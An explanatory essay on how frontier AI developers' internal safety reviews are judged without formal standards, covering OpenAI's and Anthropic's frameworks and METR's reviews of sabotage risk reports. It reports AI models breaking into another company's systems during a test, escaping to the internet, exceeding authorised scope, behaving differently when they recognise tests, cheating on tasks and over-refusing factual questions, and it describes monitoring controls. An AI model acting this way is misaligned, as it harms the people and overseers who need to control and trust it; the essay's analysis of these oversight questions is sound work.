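# Who judges AI developers' internal safety reviews before formal standards exist

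## What is judged, and what "adequate" can mean without a standard

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangers, write their own safety rules, and decide whether each model is safe enough to use or sell. This process is called an internal safety review. For most of these dangers, no technical standard defines an adequate result, and statutes and official codes have only begun to address this question. Nonprofit evaluators, panels that publish scorecards, watchdog groups, and journalists therefore also judge the reviews. An informal arbiter is a person or body whose judgment influences others even though no law gives it authority to decide.

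A review usually starts with capability tests, which measure the harm a model could do, either through misuse or on its own. They may check, for example, whether it can help a novice grow a pathogen or break into a company's network. Safeguard tests then measure how well protections work, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Staff record their conclusion about the remaining risk, and named people in the company decide whether to continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

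Outsiders see this mostly through documents that the company chooses to publish. In a safety framework, a developer states which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Google DeepMind published one in early 2024. According to Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, it listed capabilities the company intended to test for and stronger protections it might require depending on the results. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports that model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level.

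*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in internal safety reviews: the firm that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The paper also reports that the British and American government testing institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Several of its authors work for third-party assessors (outside organisations that test models or examine developers' safety claims), so they have a stake in more outside testing. But the conflict of interest would exist even if everyone at the company acted in good faith.

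### Conformity and adequacy

An arbiter might want to know whether the developer did what its own rules or the law require, which is conformity. It might also want to know whether what the developer did is enough for the risk, whatever its rules require, which is adequacy.

A developer can do everything it promised in a safety review and still have an inadequate review. Suppose it promises to check, in English, whether its model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Staff run every promised test, the model refuses each time, and the company publishes the results on schedule. Then somebody asks in Portuguese and gets a full answer. Conversely, a company that promised a report within 30 days and took 45 has broken its rule, though its testing may have been excellent.

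Engineers make nearly the same distinction between verification and validation. An outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), defines verification as checking a product against its specification and validation as checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. Validation is harder because it requires knowing the user and the setting. A general-purpose AI model has millions of users and no single setting, which is a large part of why adequacy is so hard to judge here.

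Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organisations manage AI risks. A company can earn a certificate under it by having the right policies, processes and paperwork, and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, because the certificate does not measure the model's behaviour.

### Five yardsticks, one release

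A judge needs something to compare a review with before calling it adequate. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use the company's stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where regulation gives no answer, a judge can use any of five criteria, which can lead to different conclusions about the same release.

Larkfield, an invented developer, has a safety framework with two thresholds. If a new model scores 60% or more on a 200-question test about troubleshooting work with dangerous pathogens, Larkfield must add a filter that blocks at least 95% of harmful requests in trials. The model answers 142 questions correctly, or 71%, so it needs the filter. Staff spend five days sending 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter blocks 970 of them. The safety chief writes that "a malicious user will not be able to obtain meaningful help", and the chief executive approves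 the release.

| Yardstick | What the judge compares the review with | Larkfield's result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own promises | The thresholds and steps in its safety framework | Pass |
| Peers' practice | What other developers do with similar models | Fail |
| Other industries' rules | What regulators demand of, say, drugs or reactors | Depends on the industry |
| Soundness of the argument | Whether the evidence supports the written conclusion | Fail |
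| The judge's own view of acceptable risk | The danger the judge would tolerate | Depends on the judge |

Larkfield meets its own target, since 97% is more than 95%. Suppose that two competitors with similar models each report blocking 99% and each gave outside testers three weeks to attack the filter. Larkfield then falls short of its peers, because it let through three times as many requests and had no outside testing. But this comparison depends on what the competitors report. If they had reported 90%, the same review would have looked good, even though the model would have been no less dangerous.

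Larkfield meets one test used in other industries but not another. Karnofsky notes that American drug approval generally requires empirical studies of a drug's effects on indicators fixed in advance, and Larkfield fixed its indicators before running its trial. Nuclear regulators go further and put numbers on the risk itself, concentrating on accidents that would damage the reactor core. Larkfield has a figure for its filter but not for the chance that somebody uses the model to cause an outbreak.

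The weakest part of the review is its argument. The trials measured single requests, but the conclusion is about a malicious user, who can try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Larkfield could reply that it closes an account after three blocked requests, which cuts the chance to about 9% per account, but a user with ten accounts would still have about a 60% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. The 30 failures might all share one odd phrasing, in which case anyone who learns it would get through every time and no one else would. Either way, the evidence doesn't support the sentence the safety chief wrote.

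That leaves the judge's own view of how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two judges agree that the release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. One would accept anything below 1 in 10,000 because of the model's benefits to medicine. The other would accept only a risk below 1 in a million. They would reach opposite verdicts despite agreeing on every fact, and further testing of the filter would not resolve their disagreement.

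### The part an accountant would find missing

In what accountants call an assurance engagement, an established type of engagement, an independent professional examines something so that other people can rely on the result. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the rules for subjects other than past financial results.

The main roles in an assurance engagement are easy to identify for an AI release. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for the thing under examination. The developer's own safety staff usually measure it. The practitioner, who could be a third-party assessor if the company allowed one in, gathers evidence and writes a conclusion. The intended users are whoever will rely on that conclusion, such as customers, governments or the public. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from an English accountancy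 institute, explains that the company's own board can also be the intended user, with management answering for the operations and the board reading the report. Even then, the practitioner is a separate party, so a review by staff who report to their own executives is not an assurance engagement.

The criteria are the benchmarks against which everyone measures. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. Larkfield's 95% threshold is understandable and public. But its neutrality is doubtful because Larkfield chose the figure itself, and it is hardly complete because it applies to single requests, while attackers can retry.

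Suitable criteria are missing here, and accountants treat their absence as serious. A practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable must raise the problem. If nobody can fix it, the practitioner must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then may not claim to have followed IAASB's standard. An accountant could probably accept the job of checking whether Larkfield kept its promises, but would need criteria that don't exist yet to judge whether the release was safe enough.

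Where no standard exists, an auditor can use criteria written for the engagement. Brown distinguishes these from established criteria, which recognised bodies issue, and says most AI auditing relies on the first kind. The practitioner must then show that the criteria are suitable. Brown's evidence is from audits of very large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Auditors coped well enough with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. But criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms were largely absent, and each firm built its own from the wording of the law. Brown's firm, BABL AI, trains auditors and lobbied for the accountants' framework in those audits, so Brown is not neutral about the framework's merits. If anything, that interest makes Brown's admission that criteria were lacking more convincing.

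Reviewing an AI model poses a difficulty that auditing a balance sheet doesn't, because a model can respond differently to the same request on different days. Brown points out that the profession has not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample. Larkfield's 1,000 requests might be plenty or far too few.

### How far formal standards have got

Here, "standard" means only a document, reached by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Lane (2026) uses this definition, which comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*. Writing under contract for NIST in January 2026, Lane described the development of AI standards as being at an early stage.

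NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it gives standards bodies to start from. Its project page of 30 July 2026 listed two. One is a draft on public documentation for models and datasets, with comments open until 16 September; ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the first document from the pilot. The other, on testing, was still an outline, in which NIST rules out specific technical requirements because the field "is developing too rapidly". When the testing draft is ready, it goes to an American committee, which may propose it to the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. The subcommittee may take it up and would probably change it.

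NIST has also drafted a separate evaluation framework, AI 200-2, called TEVV-Athlon. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that an organisation uses to build its own assessment from its own objectives. Comments were due by 6 October 2026.

ISO and IEC have a management standard, 42001, but according to an earlier NIST plan that Lane quotes, relatively few of their AI subcommittee's projects dealt with measurement. Brown wrote in May 2026 that ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing standards that would eventually cover technical claims about AI systems. Going by their stated scope, none of the NIST drafts would let Larkfield determine whether blocking 97% is enough.

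### Whether tests can do the work of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that people already use the many available AI tests as a substitute for standards, and that this is a mistake. A standard gets its authority from the way people make it: experts in the relevant harm take part, competing interests argue, and a recognised body runs the process. In other technical fields, people first agree on a standard and then test products against it. In AI, the test comes first, often from the company that sells the product, and no agreement on a standard follows.

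Abdu and Jacobs see two harms in this. First, with no consensus on which test suits which purpose, a company can pick the test that makes it look good. Larkfield could have chosen a harder set of 200 questions, scored 55%, and avoided any obligation to add a filter. Second, a company that publishes a test for child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on the subject, when it has shown only that it can write a test. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, with the public interest represented in both, and don't think that making evaluations look more like standards would help.

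Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They quote Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the science of AI testing immature and asked for money to improve it. They read this as a case for delaying regulation, but the passage can just as easily be read as a request for the means to make auditing work.

Still, people do use missing standards as a reason to wait. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered mandatory evaluations, opponents cited the lack of standards and the cost, which one business group put at hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit. The agency replied in *Required Evaluations* (2024) that independent evaluation checks false claims and gives developers a reason to build better tests, and that the costs are manageable, for instance if one board develops audit standards for everyone.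 Anyone who wants standards first is in an awkward position, because opponents of scrutiny can make the same demand to put it off indefinitely.

Karnofsky argues that AI companies should make safety commitments before formal standards exist. Reactor safety deals with a limited set of accidents that engineers understand, whereas the worry about AI covers a huge range of harms from systems that nobody had built when he wrote in December 2024. There were no case histories to learn from, and agreement on mature practice could take decades. He therefore wants companies to treat safety commitments the way they treat software, by publishing a rough version, finding out what's wrong with it, and revising it. He rejects both halting AI development until risk management matures and leaving it unrestricted until then. He suggests that critics spend less time on the lack of rigour and more on how often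 companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

He is right that no committee in 2024 could have set the correct block rate for a model that didn't exist. But this is a reason to write frameworks early, not a reason to trust an early framework for deciding whether a release is safe enough. The frequency of revision is also a poor measure by itself. Larkfield could lower its threshold from 95% to 90% next spring and to 85% in the autumn, citing experience each time, and score very well. A critic would need to know whether each change tightened or loosened the rule, and whether anyone outside Larkfield had a say.

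## Developers as judges of their own reviews

Published safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Companies, rather than governments, chose these levels, and each company decides for itself when a model has reached one.

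### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that open a new route to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

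A review begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI whose job is to challenge the evidence. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, which may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory trials or outside evaluators. The group weighs all the evidence it has, including doubts about the tests, and isn't bound by the scores.

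If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, which protection blocks each route, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A High model must meet this standard before release, and a Critical model must also meet it during development. OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its more sensible structure and for taking seriously the danger from misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and faults the sections on safeguards for not setting a level of assurance.

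The group's answer is only a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The group is also supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

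The board oversees the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require anyone to ask the board before a release. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches.

### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

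Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written such a standard in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. The company announced this on 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked the two events and promised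 to "evolve" the company's Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* used stronger language, describing a rewrite already under way.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

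It is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. OpenAI could argue that the controls it introduced in August amounted to a Critical standard, and that work continued only where they applied. But on 1 September it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2, which contains no Critical standard. Outsiders could therefore compare Astra's protections only with OpenAI's own description of them.

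That description included substantial evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also used scenarios modelled on the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't publish a score that would have stopped the release. Other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, are still needed for the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. After the release decision, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, according to a 22 September entry in the change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

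The August changes mostly concerned daily practice. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. For models at least as capable as Sol, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

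On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a flaw in network settings and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article summarises *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November 2026, which describes a new process built on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must now produce stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases. It has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

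This moves the judgement earlier, which makes sense because both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape happened before any release. OpenAI's leaders still judge the safety case made by their own staff, although the company has separately promised to let outside evaluators work on its premises.

### Anthropic: two signatures and a trust

Anthropic's process gives more people a formal role. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. Staff tested a model and wrote up its capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer made the final decision together. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision, the reports and any criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The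 trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic has also assigned an internal team to challenge some of its documents. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a separate review of the argument in the company's first report, written in 2025, on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed it from outside.

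Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, changed what these people read. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list its safety goals, and Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together. Anthropic (2026) calls 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" in its public version log, but none of the log's entries for 2026 mentions a change in who signs. Version 3.2, in April, did strengthen the trust, which can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

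This arrangement is more independent than OpenAI's, in which management appoints the Safety Advisory Group and the group decides whether to seek an outside opinion. Anthropic can't pick a friendly reviewer if the trustees object. But there is no mention in the log's entry of a power for the trust to block a release if a review goes badly.

The roadmaps are a weaker check, since Anthropic both writes the goals and reports when it has met them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The public has only Anthropic's word that the report is finished and can't assess its quality.

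### Two verdicts from the inside

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published or accidentally revealed a decision about whether to release one of its own models publicly. OpenAI decided against release and Anthropic decided in favor, using different criteria.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account that OpenAI had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, meaning that it sometimes exceeded the permissions it was given for a task. This behavioural criterion resembles an argument that version 2 of the framework accepts as evidence against danger from a misaligned model, that the model consistently follows instructions. OpenAI lists an attempt to escape a container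 as an example of evidence against that claim. Neither the framework nor the Reuters story gives a limit on how often a model may overstep before it counts as unreliable.

Outsiders could check almost none of this because they couldn't run the model. The decision is some evidence of good faith, since holding back a finished product costs money. But it shows only that GPT-6.1 didn't meet OpenAI's standard for release, not what that standard is. Shelving the public release also doesn't show whether OpenAI uses the model internally.

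The tests are also imperfect because a model may recognise one and change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the tester wants, as OpenAI explains in a later post on how it measures alignment. OpenAI found that models especially prone to this kind of guessing respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for ranking models, which is what OpenAI needs to say that Astra improved on Sol. They are less useful for estimating how often a model will overstep in real use, and a release decision depends on that estimate.

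Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the system card, the company rated the model's misalignment risk, meaning the risk that it acts on aims its developer didn't intend, as "low". This rating covers overall risk, which depends on the model's capabilities and on monitoring as well as on its behaviour. A model that sometimes oversteps its permissions could still pose a low risk if it lacked the skill to do serious damage, or if monitoring would catch it in time. A very capable model could pose a high risk even after passing every behavioural test, if the tests were poor.

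The "low" rating isn't tied to a measurable quantity. In February, Anthropic had described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". If the two documents use the same scale, the rating rose one step in seven months, but readers can't tell how much more risk that step represents. Also in February, Anthropic conceded that it had become hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it promised a written sabotage report for each more capable model, which gives critics an argument to challenge.

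Outsiders could check more about Opus 5.5 than about GPT-6.1. Paying customers can test how Opus 5.5 behaves, and anyone can look for gaps in the published reasoning. But outsiders can't see how Anthropic uses the model on its own code and systems, or how much of that work its monitors cover. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports partly to make up for this. If the two companies had swapped criteria, the decisions might have gone the other way. With enough monitoring, GPT-6.1 might have passed Anthropic's test of overall risk, and outsiders don't know whether Opus 5.5 would have passed OpenAI's test of scope.

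### When the rule's authors rewrite it

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to specific safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, and it had pledged to pause if it couldn't. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

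Anthropic presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and gave three reasons for it. First, the science of testing had not kept up, so months could pass in which nobody could show that a model was dangerous or that it was safe, and rules triggered by a threshold work badly under that uncertainty. Second, a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Protecting a model from the best-resourced state hackers, for example, would probably take help from governments, which had shown little interest in regulation. Third, if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

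The third argument is the most important, and it has some merit, because a pause by one company out of five might reduce the total risk very little. But that was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge knowing that it had competitors. A promise like this is meant to bind the company when keeping it would hurt, as it would when the company is behind or level with its rivals. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, contain no exception for competition either, although Anthropic sets the thresholds that would trigger them.

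Critics also worried about the loss of a clear line. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine in February 2026 that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The panel behind a published scorecard of AI companies has also criticised weakened pledges. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept its old pledge by establishing when the model crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards were ready by then, and whether the company stopped if they weren't. Now they must assess whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead and whether its Risk Report is convincing, and Anthropic makes the first judgement on both.

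Anthropic softened the change slightly in April with version 3.1, which states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It already had that freedom, so the statement adds nothing outsiders could hold it to. The same version settled an ambiguity in the threshold for AI research, which refers to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers had asked whether this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first. This sets the higher bar, since progress also depends on computing power and researchers could probably become twice as productive without doubling the overall pace. Anthropic described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The company may well have always meant this, but it was still deciding the meaning of a rule that binds it.

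Smaller cases show the same mechanism. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a lapse that nobody outside would have noticed, but it also meant that the company relaxed a rule after breaking it. In May 2025 the company narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

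OpenAI has done something similar. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that version 2 no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion needed remedies across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which it had written into the same document. Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This clause is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly admit that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival.

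As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to OpenAI's framework and the chief executive decides. The procedure is slightly stricter in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules. It requires staff to present material changes to the board's safety committee and to publish the reasons within 30 days of the update. This makes it harder to change a rule quietly, but not much harder to change it at all, because the reasons can appear after the change has taken effect. The document also brings back harmful manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

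### Judgement by peers

Other developers are obvious candidates to judge a company's safety review because they understand the technology and have the staff and computers to test it. But they also compete with that company and share its interest in keeping regulation light.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a report on when outside assessment is appropriate. This matters because its members' frameworks mostly let them decide when to seek it. OpenAI, for example, commits to bringing in outside testers when it judges that a release "warrants" deeper testing, and only if testing is "available and feasible". A common industry view of when outside assessment is appropriate could leave companies less room to interpret such clauses. But the companies that would have to give assessors access also fund the Forum,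 and its report can't give assessors a right to that access.

Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further in the summer of 2025 and tested each other's models. They published the results in August in two reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the outer filters on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

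Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse much more readily than its own models, including requests for help with drug synthesis and planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on most measures. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few errors but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules.

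Both companies published findings that embarrassed them, which suggests the exercise was more than marketing. It also revealed differences that neither would have found alone, since each had built its tests around the faults it expected in its own models. For the same reason, the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. A test that Anthropic developed on Claude may detect Claude's habits better than GPT's, and each company knew far more about how to get the best results from its own models.

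The exercise also covered less than an internal safety review does. The models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. Neither company examined how the other had decided to release its models, who had approved the decision, what the safety staff had advised or how the models behaved in internal use. Anthropic could report that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help with an attack, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had known this before releasing the model.

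## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has examined how a developer concludes that a model is safe, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not do when they tested each other's models. METR is a donor-funded nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, though critics dispute how independent it is of the companies it assesses. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three arguments in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR had no power to block a model's release, and Anthropic had already released the models when the reviews came out.

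### How METR grades an argument

METR identifies the major claims in a risk report and judges each one on three criteria, which it set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Adequacy of information concerns whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer sounds more certain than its evidence allows. Agreement concerns whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

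METR gives grades under the first two headings. "Sufficient" means it found no problems or only minor ones. A "significant" issue raises real doubt about a claim but doesn't change METR's view of the report's main conclusion. A "critical" issue would make METR reject that conclusion, and METR hasn't found one in any of the three reviews.

The headings are separate because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Larkfield, the invented developer, reported its filter trials openly but claimed more than the trials showed, so it would do well on information and badly on rigour. METR might still agree that Larkfield's release was safe if it knew from other sources that the model couldn't help anyone grow a pathogen.

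### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's first risk report covered sabotage, which it defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in code or poison the data that will train its successor. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Karnofsky, one of the four authors, had urged companies to publish rough safety documents and improve them later. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold for AI research, so this report was practice and nothing in the company's safety policy depended on it.

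The argument covered nine ways a model could set up a later catastrophe. It also included three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. It saw the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that the model was below the threshold. It could also talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic put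 out an open call for volunteers. METR managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is limited evidence about a company of that size, but the method is good because it tests the company's answers against the account of someone who hasn't seen them.

The checklist also exposed a mistake about how Anthropic had trained its model. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading it to catch bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to keep the intention and stop writing about it. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised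 parts of the report.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but three significant issues remained in its final review. It thought Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim almost instinctively, without any reasoning that a monitor could read. The model might also recognise tests this way, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. METR suspected that current models might be able to carry out some of these if the company took no precautions. It still considered the danger small, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

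An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, although some of those were new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before the public saw the report.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report in parallel. Bowman and colleagues name Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers. Both reviewers could read every redacted passage, as METR could, and they could presumably ask colleagues about anything unclear without a nondisclosure agreement. But they work for the company they were reviewing, so an accountant wouldn't treat their review as assurance. METR received a draft of their review, which was useful because people inside a company tend to know where its argument is weakest, and an outsider with a few weeks can start there.

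Anthropic published both reviews with the report. The forum version of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) largely agrees with the reviewers, though it does not endorse every concern and says more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. Publishing without waiting for consensus was sensible for a pilot, because a company that needed its reviewers' agreement before publishing would have a strong reason to keep pressing them until they gave in.

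### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The company again put the risk at "very low but not negligible". This time it made four general claims: that its usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult with the company's security and monitoring in place.

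For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of the stress-testing team's own review on 11 February. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR published its review in March. It again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

METR's first major objection was that many tests of the model's behaviour used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial. METR had also found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring how long a task it could complete, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this amounts to a plan to sabotage anything, but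 Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought it could have missed worse. Anthropic had considered it very likely that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide bad goals from the tests, but METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on that claim.

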